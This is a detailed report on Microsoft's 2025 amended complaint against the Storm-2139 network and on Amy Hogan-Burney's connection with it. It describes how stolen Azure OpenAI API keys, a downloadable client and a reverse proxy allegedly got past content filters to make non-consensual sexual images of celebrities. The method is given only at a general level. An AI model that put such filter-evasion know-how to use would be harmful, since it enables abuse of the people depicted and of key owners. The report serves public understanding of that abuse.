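# Amy Hogan-Burney and Microsoft's naming of the Storm-2139 defendants

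## The lawsuit and Amy Hogan-Burney's connection with it

On 27 February 2025 Microsoft filed a revised complaint in a federal court in Virginia, naming four people it had been suing as unnamed defendants: Alan Krysiak, who lives in the United Kingdom, Phát Phùng Tấn in Vietnam, Arian Yadegarnia in Iran and Ricky Yuen in Hong Kong. In an announcement published the same day, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, the company alleged that the four belonged to a network it tracks as Storm-2139, whose members used other people's credentials to access Microsoft's paid AI service and make sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

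The suit came from Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit (DCU), which pursues cybercriminals through civil courts and by technical means. Amy Hogan-Burney, a former FBI and Justice Department lawyer, leads Customer Security and Trust, the larger organisation that includes the DCU. That role is her connection with the case, since other people wrote the announcements and signed the complaint.

### The service and its keys

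Businesses can use OpenAI's models, including the GPT text models and the image generator DALL·E, on Microsoft's cloud through the Azure OpenAI Service. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 27 February, a customer signs an agreement, meets eligibility criteria that Microsoft sets, and pays according to use. The customer's software then sends requests to Microsoft's computers over the internet. The complaint gives the example of a request for a picture of Clippy, Microsoft's old cartoon paperclip, in a cowboy hat. The request has fields for the text description (the prompt), the number of images, the style and the quality, and the reply contains a web address for the finished picture.

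The service filters both the prompt and the output with classifiers that sort harmful content into four categories (hate, sexual, violence and self-harm) and grade it at four severity levels. By default, it also rewrites prompts for DALL·E, partly to handle requests for pictures of public figures. Microsoft's rules ban all sexually explicit content.

The service relies on an API key to establish who is making a request. The key is a string of 52 randomly generated letters and numbers that the customer's software attaches to each request. Microsoft also offers a second method, a token from its identity system Entra ID, but the key is the default for most Azure services. Anyone who has the key can use the service, and their use reduces the balance of the customer who owns the key.

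Keys leak easily when programmers leave them in source code they publish, and some people write scraping tools to find them. Microsoft tells its customers to check code before releasing it, to replace keys regularly, and preferably to use Entra ID for production systems.

It is less clear how the defendants obtained their keys than Microsoft's publicity suggests. In the February post, Microsoft wrote that the credentials were "scraped from public sources". In the complaint, it admits that it does not know exactly how the defendants obtained all of them, though it sees a pattern of "systematic API Key theft" from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Both accounts could be true of different keys, but the difference affects whether the customers were partly at fault, since a key left in a public code repository is partly its owner's mistake and a key taken in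 a break-in may not be.

### From discovery to lawsuit

Microsoft says it discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content. It does not say how it noticed. One plausible explanation is that the service flags repeated harmful prompts for staff to review, and ordinarily stores prompts and images for up to thirty days. The company alleges that the misuse continued until at least September, and would have gone on longer had it not cancelled and replaced the keys.

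Microsoft filed the lawsuit on 19 December 2024 in the Eastern District of Virginia, where it went to Judge Michael Nachmanoff, according to Law360's docket summary, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). None of the people Microsoft later named appears to live near there. Microsoft argues that it can sue them in Virginia because the alleged network used one web address ending in ".org" and another ending in ".net", and the organisations that run those two endings are both in Reston, Virginia. It adds that the network's software copied images to an Amazon computer in the state. If those connections are not enough, Microsoft relies on a federal rule that lets a court count a foreign defendant's dealings with the United States as a whole.

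In December, Microsoft's lawsuit listed its ten defendants only as "Does". American courts let a plaintiff use this placeholder for a person whose real name the plaintiff does not know or chooses to withhold, and substitute the name later. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme*, Microsoft said at the time that it did not know who the defendants were or where they lived. It could identify them only by the websites and tools they used, though it thought at least three were outside the United States.

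A plaintiff who sues an unnamed defendant can use discovery, the court-backed process for obtaining evidence, to find out who the defendant is. Microsoft credits "investigation and discovery" with identifying Doe 1 as Yadegarnia. Courts can also allow a plaintiff to serve papers on a person without a known name or address. For example, *Amadey-StealC* (2026), a notice Microsoft posted on a public web page in a later DCU suit in Florida, informed five Does that they had 21 days to respond. The judge had allowed Microsoft to serve them electronically.

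In the February version of the complaint, Microsoft sues under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal hacking law that allows victims to sue and prosecutors to bring charges. It also sues under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works (here, Microsoft's own software), and the federal racketeering statute, RICO, under which it labels the defendants the "Azure Abuse Enterprise". Microsoft adds a trademark claim because the service stamps each image with hidden data naming Microsoft as its source. Law360 files the whole case under "Trademark". The remaining two claims, under Virginia law, are for interfering with Microsoft's property and with its customers' contracts.

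Microsoft asks for court orders and money. On the copyright counts, as an alternative to proving its actual losses, it proposes $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, or $500,000 to $6.25 million per count. Because the suit is civil, it cannot result in prison sentences, which would require a criminal prosecution.

### The sealed weeks and the unsealing

Before any trial, Microsoft obtained a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let it seize a website it considered essential to the operation. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if the plaintiff shows that serious harm would occur before the other side could be heard. Under the federal rules, such an order generally lasts no more than fourteen days unless the judge extends it. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the defendants and can last until the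 case ends. To get one, the plaintiff has to show, among other things, that it will probably win, which is much easier than proving the case. A judge therefore found Microsoft's early evidence good enough to allow the seizure, but did not reach a verdict on the ten Does, let alone on four people whom Microsoft had not yet named.

Microsoft had used this procedure in the same court before. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause Re Preliminary Injunction* (2020), from a suit against two John Does, temporarily restrained the defendants and required them to explain why the court should not issue a preliminary injunction.

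Microsoft filed that earlier case under seal, so neither the public nor the defendants could read the papers. It did the same in December 2024, according to *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The likely reason is that defendants who knew a seizure was coming could move or wipe their website within hours. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, the company's first public statement on the case, Steven Masada wrote that seizing the website would help Microsoft gather evidence about the people involved, work out how they made money, and disrupt any further infrastructure it found.

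TechTarget's *Microsoft targets AI deepfake cybercrime network in lawsuit* dates that statement to 10 January 2025. The court papers became public the same Friday, according to Law360, though Akin Gump gives only "mid-January". The news led people who followed or belonged to the group to blame one another, and seven weeks later Microsoft filed the complaint with the four names.

The signature page of that document is mistakenly dated 2024, but the court's stamp is dated 27 February 2025. The heading includes the word "Proposed", which lawyers usually add to a revised complaint when they attach it to a request for the judge's permission to file it. Law360 lists the case under a title that includes "Does 4-10", which matches the revised list of defendants better than the original ten. This suggests that the revision took effect, though a case title is weak evidence of what a judge decided.

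### Who wrote what, and where Hogan-Burney comes in

Masada, who wrote the January statement, is an assistant general counsel at the DCU. He also wrote the February post, according to CyberScoop and The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme*. Outside lawyers wrote the complaint. Joshua Carrigan of the firm Orrick, Herrington & Sutcliffe signed it, and several Orrick colleagues are listed below him. The only Microsoft employee among the lawyers is Richard Boscovich, listed as "of counsel" (an adviser on the case), and Hogan-Burney's name does not appear.

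"I'm in cybersecurity by accident," Hogan-Burney told a Microsoft colleague in the Afternoon Cyber Tea podcast interview *How Microsoft Is Redefining Global Cyber Defense* (2025). She trained as an engineer, went to law school to become a patent attorney, and was bored once she became one. She then clerked for judges in Washington, where she worked on disputes over spent nuclear fuel. That experience helped her get an FBI job dealing with weapons of mass destruction, but her security clearance took about a year, and by the time she arrived the job was no longer available. She rotated through other jobs instead, including one at the Justice Department that involved cyber work, and stayed in the field.

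At Microsoft she first managed the team that handles the company's legal obligations to police and national security agencies, according to Lawfare's *Amy Hogan-Burney*. She also led privacy compliance around the time the European Union's data protection law came in, and she led the DCU. By 2023 she had moved up to become general manager of Cybersecurity Policy and Protection, a group that included the DCU and teams for regulation and digital diplomacy, according to Warsaw Security Forum's *Amy Hogan-Burney*.

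Her present organisation, Customer Security and Trust, is broader still, and lawsuits are a small part of its work. Microsoft's *Tom Burt* (2019), published when Burt was its head, described a team of engineers, lawyers, policy advocates and cybercrime investigators whose duties ranged from checking products against internal security policies to arguing for cybersecurity policy around the world.

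Her exact title on the day of the naming is harder to establish. The policy blog's author page, Microsoft's *Amy Hogan-Burney*, lists her as "CVP", for corporate vice president, on posts as far back as April 2022. The Warsaw profile indicates that she did not yet hold that rank then, so the page evidently applies a later title to old posts. A joint post from 23 April 2025, eight weeks after the naming, gives her title as "Vice President, Customer Security & Trust". She was a corporate vice president by the podcast in November, and still had that title on a post of 1 May 2026. She therefore held a senior position in the organisation close to the time of the amended complaint, but the public record does not show whether she approved the decision to name the four or took any part in it.

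The author page has no post about the case, and no posts at all between July 2024 and April 2025, when Microsoft discovered the misuse, sued and named the defendants. Little can be inferred from that gap. Hogan-Burney used to announce the DCU's operations herself, including the disruption of a criminal botnet (a network of hijacked computers) in April 2022 and an action against the abuse of security tools a year later. Her more recent posts cover broader topics such as regulation, encryption and the defences of water utilities, and Masada has taken over at least some of the case announcements. On Microsoft's list of cybersecurity posts, for instance, his name is on the March 2026 announcement about Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service.

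No remark by Hogan-Burney on Storm-2139 turned up in news coverage or interviews. She spent a good part of the November podcast on the DCU's work, but the cases she chose were a fraud run from Indian call centres against older people in Japan and a phishing platform that had hit hospitals. The sternest sentence in the publicity about Storm-2139 is Masada's: "the weaponization of our AI technology by online actors will not be tolerated".

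## What the amended complaint says about the people, the tools and the images

A plaintiff has to tie each defendant to particular acts. In its 42-page amended complaint, Microsoft does this more thoroughly for some people than for others. It devotes one paragraph to each of the four named men, then attributes most of the misconduct to "Defendants" in general, which makes it hard to tell who allegedly did what.

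### The four named men

Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, alias "Fiz", was previously identified as Doe 1. Microsoft alleges that he had access to and controlled the public web page distributing the network's image-making program, the online repository holding the program's source code, and stolen Azure API keys. He is the only one of the four whom Microsoft individually links to the program.

The paragraphs on Alan Krysiak, alias "Drago", of the United Kingdom and Phát Phùng Tấn, alias "Asakuri", of Vietnam are almost identical. Each man allegedly had web domains, stolen customer credentials and a version of a reverse proxy, a server that passes requests and replies between users and a service. Both versions allegedly worked with the Azure OpenAI Service and with several other companies' AI services. The only real difference is that Microsoft alleges Tấn had "access to and control over" these things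 and Krysiak only "access to" them, without explaining why. The evidence about Krysiak may be thinner, or the drafting may be hurried. In a later catch-all paragraph, which applies to Krysiak even if he lacked control, Microsoft alleges that every defendant controlled, directed, assisted or encouraged the conduct, or could have controlled it.

Ricky Yuen, alias "cg-dot", appears to live in Hong Kong. His alleged version of the proxy worked with Google's cloud, using "what appear to be stolen Google API keys". Nothing in the complaint's paragraph about him concerns Microsoft's own service, so he faces fewer claims than the other three.

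### The unnamed people

Doe 2 lives in Illinois and allegedly had access to the reverse proxy tool. Microsoft dropped its claims against Doe 2 because a criminal case might overlap with the civil one, but it did so "without prejudice", meaning it can sue again later. It still lists Doe 2 among the "Infrastructure Provider Defendants" and as a member of the alleged racketeering enterprise.

Doe 3 appears to live in Austria, and Microsoft links this person to a website that was part of the network's infrastructure. It is unclear whether Doe 3 is still a defendant. The complaint's heading lists only the four named men and Does 4 to 10, but Microsoft directs most of its claims at Doe 3 as well.

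Does 4 to 10 are the alleged users. Microsoft knows Does 4 to 7 by their online aliases and alleges that they made harmful content, including misogynistic sexual images of celebrities. Does 8 to 10 appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. They allegedly used the service without permission while somebody else was paying for it, but do not seem to have made anything that broke its content rules.

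The complaint's list of defendants differs from the one in the press coverage. The Record reported that, according to Microsoft, the four named men and two Americans were all among the ten original Does. In the complaint, Microsoft links only Yadegarnia and the person in Illinois to original Does. It gives no earlier number for Krysiak, Yuen or Tấn, describes Does 8 to 10 as "newly discovered", and does not mention the second American, who is in Florida according to its blog post. The amendment therefore seems to have changed who was on the list as well as naming some of them.

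### Three groups or two

In the February post, Microsoft divides Storm-2139 into three groups: creators, who built the tools; providers, who modified and supplied them; and users, who made the images. In the complaint, it uses only two groups, infrastructure providers and end users. Microsoft classes all four named men as infrastructure providers and does not class any of them as a user in either document.

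The post is inconsistent about what the four did. Microsoft introduces them as "the primary developers of malicious tools", but of the four, its diagram of the network lists only Yuen as a creator, alongside an unnamed American. It lists Yadegarnia, Krysiak and Tấn as providers. CyberScoop's description of the four as "key players" is safer.

The diagram is also hard to reconcile with the complaint. Yadegarnia allegedly controlled the source code of the program that users ran, which sounds like the work of a creator. Yuen allegedly adapted a proxy to run on Google's cloud, which fits Microsoft's definition of a provider. The distinction could affect how much blame each man deserves, because someone who runs a proxy on stolen keys is taking part in the theft, while a programmer can publish proxy code that other people run with keys they have paid for.

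The numbers differ too:

| Microsoft's account | People behind the tools | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Amended complaint, February 2025 | 6, including Doe 2 | 7, of whom 4 allegedly made harmful images |
| Diagram in the post, February 2025 | 7 | 6 or 8 |
| Feature article, May 2025 | 6 | 10 |

The seventh person in the diagram is probably the one in Florida. It is uncertain who the diagram's users are because its written description counts six figures but lists eight flags. The description is also unreliable about which flags appear. It gives Tấn a Chinese flag, and it lists the Netherlands where the complaint has Paraguay, and Switzerland where the complaint has Denmark. The flags in each pair look similar.

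In the May feature, Microsoft wrote that the complaint "alleges another 10 people" used the tools to get around safeguards and make images that broke its terms. This figure is a bigger problem, because the February complaint makes that allegation against four people. The writer may have confused the users with the ten original Does, or Microsoft may have found more users by May.

### How the alleged service worked

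The May feature also describes how the case began. According to Microsoft, Phillip Misner, who heads its AI Incident Detection and Response team, learned on a Friday afternoon in July that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. His team cancelled the key, then saw more stolen keys appear on an anonymous message board, and the response grew to involve the whole company. The earliest misconduct that Microsoft dates in the complaint took place on Friday 26 July 2024, so the dated record probably starts on the day Microsoft noticed the problem. Microsoft alleges that the defendants began conspiring earlier.

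The feature repeats the claim that customers had left the keys publicly exposed. But in a footnote to the complaint, Microsoft says at least one defendant had been active on a website known for trading breached data. That does not prove any of these keys came from a breach, but it may be why the lawyers left the question open.

Microsoft describes the service as two pieces of software. The first was a program that users downloaded from a public web page and ran on their own computers. It had a simple form for requesting pictures, so people who could not write code could use a stolen key. The program sent each request to the second, a reverse proxy, which attached a stolen key and forwarded the request to the Azure OpenAI Service, where it appeared to come from a paying customer. When a picture came back, the proxy saved a copy on the Amazon computer in Virginia, recorded the prompt, and sent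 the picture to the user.

Many ordinary websites use reverse proxies. Microsoft alleges that this one also altered the traffic passing through it, that its operators set it up specifically to reach other people's Azure accounts, and that the software helped users get past the content filters. By May 2025, Microsoft said it had dealt with the methods they used.

The evidence that anyone resold access is thin. In the post, Microsoft wrote that providers often offered "varying tiers of service and payment". In the complaint, Microsoft alleges that Yadegarnia, Tấn, Krysiak, Doe 3 "and/or" Yuen sold the network's capabilities to others, along with detailed instructions. Because of the "and/or", the allegation would be true even if only one of them had sold anything. Microsoft gives no prices, customer numbers or income, although it asks the court to make the defendants hand over their profits.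 Microsoft also suggests a simpler motive, that the defendants wanted to use an expensive service without paying for it.

### The images and the data attached to them

Microsoft alleges that the defendants made "thousands of harmful images". CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft also used the word "thousands" in its original complaint in December, so it had not given a more exact figure publicly after two more months of investigation.

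The amended complaint describes misogynistic images, other sexually explicit content, and non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. Non-consensual intimate images are sexual images of real people, genuine or synthetic, made or shared without their consent. In May, Microsoft described the images more broadly, saying that they showed celebrities, women and people of colour, and that many were sexually explicit, misogynistic, violent or hateful. Microsoft has not published a breakdown, so how many were sexual and how many showed celebrities is unknown.

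Microsoft left the celebrities' names out of its filings to protect their privacy, and left out the prompts and pictures to avoid spreading them further. It says it has told the known victims about the images and the case. Publishing the material would have repeated the harm, so the decision is easy to defend, but it also prevents anyone outside the case from checking the count or judging how serious the images were.

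It is also unclear who made all the images. If Does 4 to 7 made them all, "thousands" would mean at least 500 each. That is possible over several weeks, but people Microsoft has not sued may have made many of them. Microsoft does not explain how it counted the images. It could have used its own stored records or the copies on the Amazon computer.

There is better public information about how Microsoft linked the images to its service. The hidden data behind its trademark claim is provenance metadata. In a policy paper on abusive AI content, Microsoft says it automatically attaches this metadata to images made with DALL·E 3 in the Azure OpenAI Service. The metadata follows Content Credentials, a standard from an industry coalition that Microsoft helped found. Investigators who found such an image elsewhere could read the metadata to see which service had produced it. Microsoft says this helped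 investigators establish the origin of "many of the discovered images".

The metadata can connect a picture to Microsoft's service, but Microsoft does not claim that it identifies the person who asked for the picture. Microsoft also alleges that the network's software could replace the original metadata with its own, so a picture without Content Credentials might still have come from Azure. That may be why Microsoft wrote "many" and not "all".

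### The seven claims and who faces them

Microsoft does not bring every claim against every person:

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | They entered its computers without permission and caused damage and loss | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn, Does 3–10 |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), circumvention | They got past the controls on its copyrighted software | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn, Does 3–10 |
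| DMCA, trafficking | They made or supplied tools and services for getting past those controls | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn, Yuen, Doe 3 |
| Trademark (Lanham Act) | They made or distributed harmful images carrying its name | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn, Does 3–7 |
| Racketeering (RICO) | They ran an enterprise through repeated fraud | The four named men, Doe 3, Does 4–7 |
| Trespass to chattels (Virginia law) | They used and burdened its computers without permission | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn, Does 3–10 |
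| Tortious interference (Virginia law) | They spent its customers' balances and so disrupted their contracts | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn, Does 3–10 |

In its trademark claim, Microsoft alleges that Yadegarnia, Tấn, Krysiak and Does 3 to 7 "generated and/or distributed" the images. This is the closest it comes to accusing any of the named men of making them. As with the sales, the wording leaves open the possibility that the three named men only passed on what others had made. The claim also depends on the metadata, because any image from which the network had removed Microsoft's name would be harder to trace and would give Microsoft less basis for a trademark claim.

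Yuen faces only the trafficking and racketeering claims. The trafficking claim against him looks weak as written, because it concerns tools for getting past Microsoft's controls, and the only tool Microsoft attributes to him personally is one that worked with Google's cloud. Microsoft would need evidence that he also supplied something for use against Azure. His Google version is more clearly relevant to the racketeering claim, where Microsoft cites it as evidence that the group was also attacking other AI companies.

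That claim requires Microsoft to prove a lot about the group. Microsoft alleges that the members formed a continuing enterprise and committed the federal crimes of wire fraud, by sending stolen keys over the internet to deceive Microsoft, and access device fraud, which covers the misuse of things like account credentials. Its evidence of personal ties is modest. It alleges that "at least two Defendants are known associates of one another", which does little to show that ten people were working together.

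Duration is another difficulty for the racketeering claim. The Supreme Court has held that crimes lasting only a few weeks or months do not amount to a racketeering pattern unless they threaten to continue. The fraud that Microsoft dates most firmly ran from 26 July to 17 September 2024, a little under eight weeks. This probably explains why Microsoft also alleges that the defendants had done similar things before and would start again if they obtained more keys. If Microsoft wins on the racketeering claim, it can recover its lawyers' fees and three times its losses.

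American courts have disagreed about whether using another person's valid password counts as circumvention under the DMCA, and a stolen API key is much like a password. Microsoft also alleges that the defendants manipulated the requests and bypassed the content filters, which would strengthen its DMCA circumvention claim if it can prove them.

Microsoft proposes $200 to $2,500 for each DMCA violation, the range that the U.S. Code's *Civil remedies* sets "per act of circumvention, device, product, component, offer, or performance of service". If a court allowed both DMCA claims in full, at 2,500 violations each, the total would be between $1 million and $12.5 million. The judge chooses the amount within the range and can reduce or cancel it for a defendant who proves that he had no reason to know he was breaking the law, though Microsoft alleges that all the defendants knew.

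Under the trafficking claim, the 2,500 should be a count of tools or services supplied, and it is not a count of images. It would be a coincidence if the number supplied matched the number of times people got past the controls. Microsoft does not explain either figure, and may have chosen a low number that it was confident of exceeding.

### The status of the document

The public copy of the complaint is a draft in some respects. Its title includes the word "Proposed", and its court stamp numbers it 39-1, which marks it as an attachment to another filing. One sentence describes the fraud as continuing until "at least January 2025 DATE", where someone evidently meant to fill in the day. The list of requests to the judge skips from 6 to 9.

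Little besides the case title at Law360 indicates whether the judge accepted the amended complaint. In March 2025, Akin Gump wrote that Microsoft had filed it but did not mention an order accepting it. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its own cases, describes the seizure of the network's domains but no judgment against any defendant.

Even an accepted complaint is only one side's account. The lawyer who signs it must have a reasonable basis for its contents, but no witness has to swear to it. Microsoft words some of its allegations tentatively, for example writing that people "appear" to live in a country or that keys "appear" stolen. It would have to prove these allegations at trial. But if a defendant never responds, an American court will generally take the factual allegations against him as true, so even the tentative ones could decide the case without being tested.

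## The reaction to the seizure, the doxxing of counsel and the referrals

Some of Microsoft's information about the alleged network came from people reacting to the lawsuit. After the company seized the website and the court papers became public in January 2025, people discussed the case online, posted details about Microsoft's lawyers, and wrote to those lawyers to accuse others. Microsoft later said anonymous tips had helped it name defendants. It also began passing evidence to law enforcement.

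### The online chatter

Microsoft wrote in its February post that people on "the group's monitored communication channels" had discussed the lawsuit and guessed at the identities of the John Does and the possible consequences. It said that in some cases group members turned on each other. It did not name the channels or explain how it knew that the people there belonged to the group.

The example Microsoft published concerns the real name of "Fiz", the alias it attributes to Yadegarnia. In a screenshot from a discussion board, an anonymous user claims that Fiz leaked his own name on two code-hosting websites, and jokes about how to spell it. Another anonymous post links to a LinkedIn profile.

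Microsoft also published a screenshot of a LinkedIn profile that it says is Fiz's. The profile is almost empty, and anyone can create one in another person's name, so it is weak evidence by itself. Microsoft may well have confirmed the name in other ways, since a court can order websites that host code to hand over their account records. But it does not say whether it already knew the name when the anonymous users posted it, so the board may have been its source.

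### The posts about Microsoft's lawyers

Microsoft said "certain members" also doxxed the lawyers representing it in the case, posting their names and personal information, along with photographs of some of them. It warned that doxxing can lead to identity theft or harassment, but did not report that any of the lawyers had experienced either.

The screenshot Microsoft published shows another anonymous post on a discussion board, by a user who claims to have photographs of the lawyers from their work profiles, archived links to those profiles, and contact information from PDF documents. Most of this was probably public already. Law firms put their lawyers' profiles online, and federal court rules require lawyers who sign a filing to give their address, email address and telephone number. Collecting these details for a hostile audience can still frighten the lawyers, and the posts Microsoft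 did not publish may have contained more private material.

Microsoft's own claim is the only public basis for linking the doxxing to Storm-2139. The board was anonymous and the lawsuit was already in the news, so the user could have been a bystander who disliked Microsoft or enjoyed the drama. Microsoft may have technical evidence about who wrote the posts, perhaps from the website it seized, but it has not published any. It does not attribute the doxxing to any of the four named men.

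Microsoft's decision to publish the LinkedIn profile in the same post is hard to reconcile with its warning about doxxing. Naming a defendant is a normal part of a lawsuit, and he can dispute the identification in court. But the suit did not require Microsoft to publish his profile, and if the company had the wrong person, it exposed someone who had nothing to do with the case.

### The emails and tips

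Microsoft says that, as a result of the doxxing, its lawyers received "a variety of emails", including several from "suspected members" of Storm-2139 who tried to blame other members. It published two of the emails.

The shorter email, with the subject line "drago", is dated Saturday 11 January 2025, the day after the court papers became public. Its sender claims that Drago is the person Microsoft is looking for, that he uses and sells Azure, and that all his information is public. The message may be unrelated to the doxxing, because the sender could have taken the lawyer's address from the court papers.

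The sender of the longer email describes a larger business, including a proxy with more than 3,500 users, and directs Microsoft to a chat server and a website that allegedly sells Azure keys. The sender alleges that the people behind the proxies steal keys, falsely claim the keys were donated, and may have taken millions from Azure. The sender lists several aliases, including "asakuri", which Microsoft attributes to Tấn, warns that these people are professionals, suggests restraining orders, and offers more information.

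If these claims are accurate, they would fill some of the gaps in the complaint. Microsoft gave no customer numbers in it and sued only seven alleged users, a tiny share of 3,500, although many of the proxy's users may never have made an image. The claim about donations could help some defendants, because Microsoft's case depends partly on what each person knew. A user who had heard that the keys were gifts might not have known they were stolen.

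The two emails point to "Drago" and "Asakuri", the aliases Microsoft attributes to Krysiak and Tấn. In the complaint, Microsoft does not match either man to one of its original Does, so the tips may have brought them into the case. In its May 2025 feature, Microsoft wrote that the lawsuit had prompted network members to turn on each other and send anonymous tips, and that this "helped investigators name defendants in court". Maurice Mason, a principal investigator at the DCU, said of the group that "they started giving up information on each other". Microsoft does not say which defendants the tips helped it name or how much they contributed.

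Nobody outside the case knows who the senders are, so their possible motives matter. A rival seller could use Microsoft to get rid of a competitor, and a guilty member could direct its attention to somebody else. The sender of the longer email, who complains about stolen keys and false claims of donations, sounds more like an unhappy user or an outsider than a member. In February, Microsoft called the senders "suspected" members. By May it called them simply "network members", without publishing more evidence about who they were.

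An unreliable source can still provide a true lead if investigators check it. In the complaint, Microsoft promises to name the remaining Does once it learns their identities through "discovery of admissible evidence". An anonymous email would usually be inadmissible as proof of its accusations, because nobody can question the writer in court. If Microsoft applied the same standard to the four men, it must have had better evidence, such as records from internet companies.

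Microsoft also chose what to publish. Both emails support its account of a group falling apart, but the lawyers may have received others that accused the wrong people or defended the men it later named. Such emails would matter to a defendant, and Microsoft had little reason to include them in a blog post. It wrote in May that naming the four had led to "more network chatter and evidence", but it did not publish that material.

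### The referrals

A criminal referral sends evidence to police or prosecutors. It is not a charge, and the authorities can decline to act on it without explaining why. Microsoft lists referrals among the DCU's regular methods.

When Microsoft named the four men on 27 February 2025, it was still "preparing" referrals to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. It had also identified one person in Illinois and another in Florida, but withheld their names "to avoid interfering with potential criminal investigations". It also gave the possibility of a criminal case as its reason for dropping Doe 2, the person in Illinois, from the suit. Neither explanation is evidence that a criminal investigation had begun.

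When civil and criminal cases run in parallel, a person at risk of prosecution can refuse to answer questions in the civil suit, and the evidence exchanged there can show a suspect what prosecutors are likely to have. Judges often pause the civil case until the criminal one is over. Microsoft avoided these problems by dropping Doe 2, but it may have given up part of its case. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows two years to sue from the act or from the discovery of the damage. For misuse that ended in September 2024, that period had run out by the autumn of 2026, unless Doe 2 had agreed to extend it. Microsoft has longer to bring its copyright and racketeering claims.

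Microsoft withheld the names of the two Americans to protect possible investigations but published the names of four men abroad, and it has not explained the difference. The most likely reason is that American prosecutors could have the two Americans arrested, so secrecy mattered more in their cases. Of the four places where the named men appear to live, only the United Kingdom had a working extradition arrangement with the United States at the time. A prosecution in Iran, Vietnam or Hong Kong would probably depend on the local authorities.

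By 8 May 2025, Microsoft had gone from preparing criminal referrals to making them. It wrote that investigators were referring "other people", in the United States and abroad, for criminal charges. The preceding sentence is about the defendants' alleged violations, so "other people" seems to mean people besides those defendants. They could include the two Americans and some of the unnamed users, but it is unclear whether Microsoft ever referred the four named men. Microsoft did not say how many people it had referred or to which agencies.

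Prosecutors who took up a referral would probably rely on hacking and fraud laws. Publishing non-consensual sexual deepfakes of adults became a federal crime only in May 2025, under the Take It Down Act, and a new criminal law cannot apply to images published in 2024. Some states had their own laws against such deepfakes by then.

### The case since February 2025

Before a court can rule against defendants who do not appear, the plaintiff has to serve them, which means formally delivering the court papers. This is slow when the defendants are abroad. A treaty, the Hague Service Convention, sets out how to serve defendants in the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, but Iran has not joined it.

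Microsoft's online list of its cases links to a public notice website for this suit. The company probably used the site to notify at least the unnamed users, as it later did in its Florida suit over the Amadey and StealC malware. The link does not show whether the judge considered any particular defendant properly served.

On the notice page for the Florida suit, Microsoft warned that if the defendants did not respond, "judgment by default may be entered" against them. For a default judgment, the court clerk first records that the defendant has failed to respond, and the judge then decides whether the plaintiff's allegations justify a judgment and how much money to award. A defendant who appears can dispute the facts. The four men could also argue that a court in Virginia has no power over them because their alleged connections to the state are thin.

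As of 6 December 2026, no public report under the case's name mentioned a defendant appearing, a default or a judgment. The only article Law360 lists for the case is dated 10 January 2025. This lack of coverage is weak evidence that nothing happened, because journalists seldom report default judgments against absent defendants. The full record is in PACER, the federal courts' paid database. Microsoft could have won without press coverage, or the case could still be open more than 21 months after Microsoft named defendants.

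The lack of news about arrests is a little more informative. Microsoft's case list, last updated on 28 July 2026, includes arrests or prison sentences in two other DCU cases but none in the Storm-2139 entry. The newest item linked there is the May 2025 feature. Microsoft announced this case as a warning to others, so it would have had good reason to add an arrest if it knew of one and was free to mention it. The news coverage of the case does not mention an arrest or charge either.

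In the May feature, Richard Boscovich of the DCU said Microsoft would keep monitoring the network and "identify additional defendants as needed". The company does not appear to have announced any since.

Criminal charges could already exist without having been reported, or could come later. American prosecutors often keep an indictment sealed until they can arrest the suspect, and a case in a foreign court might get no coverage in English. Prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most federal crimes, including the kinds of hacking and fraud Microsoft alleges, so they have until the summer of 2029 for the misuse that Microsoft dates to the summer of 2024.

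## Hogan-Burney on disrupting cybercrime, and what naming defendants has achieved

In two earlier cases, Hogan-Burney herself announced in posts that Microsoft was naming people it accused of cybercrime. She gave her reasons in those posts, and her interviews show what she thinks such action can achieve. The results of similar cases are a rough test of whether naming people works.

### Her reasons for naming people

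ZLoader was a botnet whose operators first used it to steal banking passwords and later rented it out to spread ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. In April 2022, Microsoft took over the web domains its operators used to control it. In *Notorious cybercrime gang's botnet disrupted*, Hogan-Burney (2022) identified a man in Crimea as one of the people behind a component used to distribute the ransomware.

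She wrote that Microsoft had named him to show that cybercriminals could not "hide behind the anonymity of the Internet", which is an argument about accountability. She expected ZLoader's operators to try to revive it, and did not predict that publishing his name would end it. The malware could generate new domains as backups, so the court order covered 319 of those as well as the 65 already in use.

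The second case concerned Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that allegedly created about 750 million fake Microsoft accounts for sale to other criminals. It also sold tools for getting past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. In Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime* (2023), Hogan-Burney named three men as the group's leaders and described the evidence in more detail than she had for ZLoader. Investigators had made undercover test purchases, and the men had allegedly published video tutorials for their customers.

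This time she said the goal was deterrence, and that Microsoft hoped to raise the criminals' "cost of doing business". But she was talking about the whole operation, including the seizure of the group's websites, and gave no separate reason for publishing the names. She also expected other criminals to adapt.

She put her name to the position in both posts, but they are company posts, and other people may have helped write them. Her statement in the Storm-1152 post that "no disruption is complete in one day" also appears word for word in Masada's post on Storm-2139.

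### Repeated disruption and the need for police

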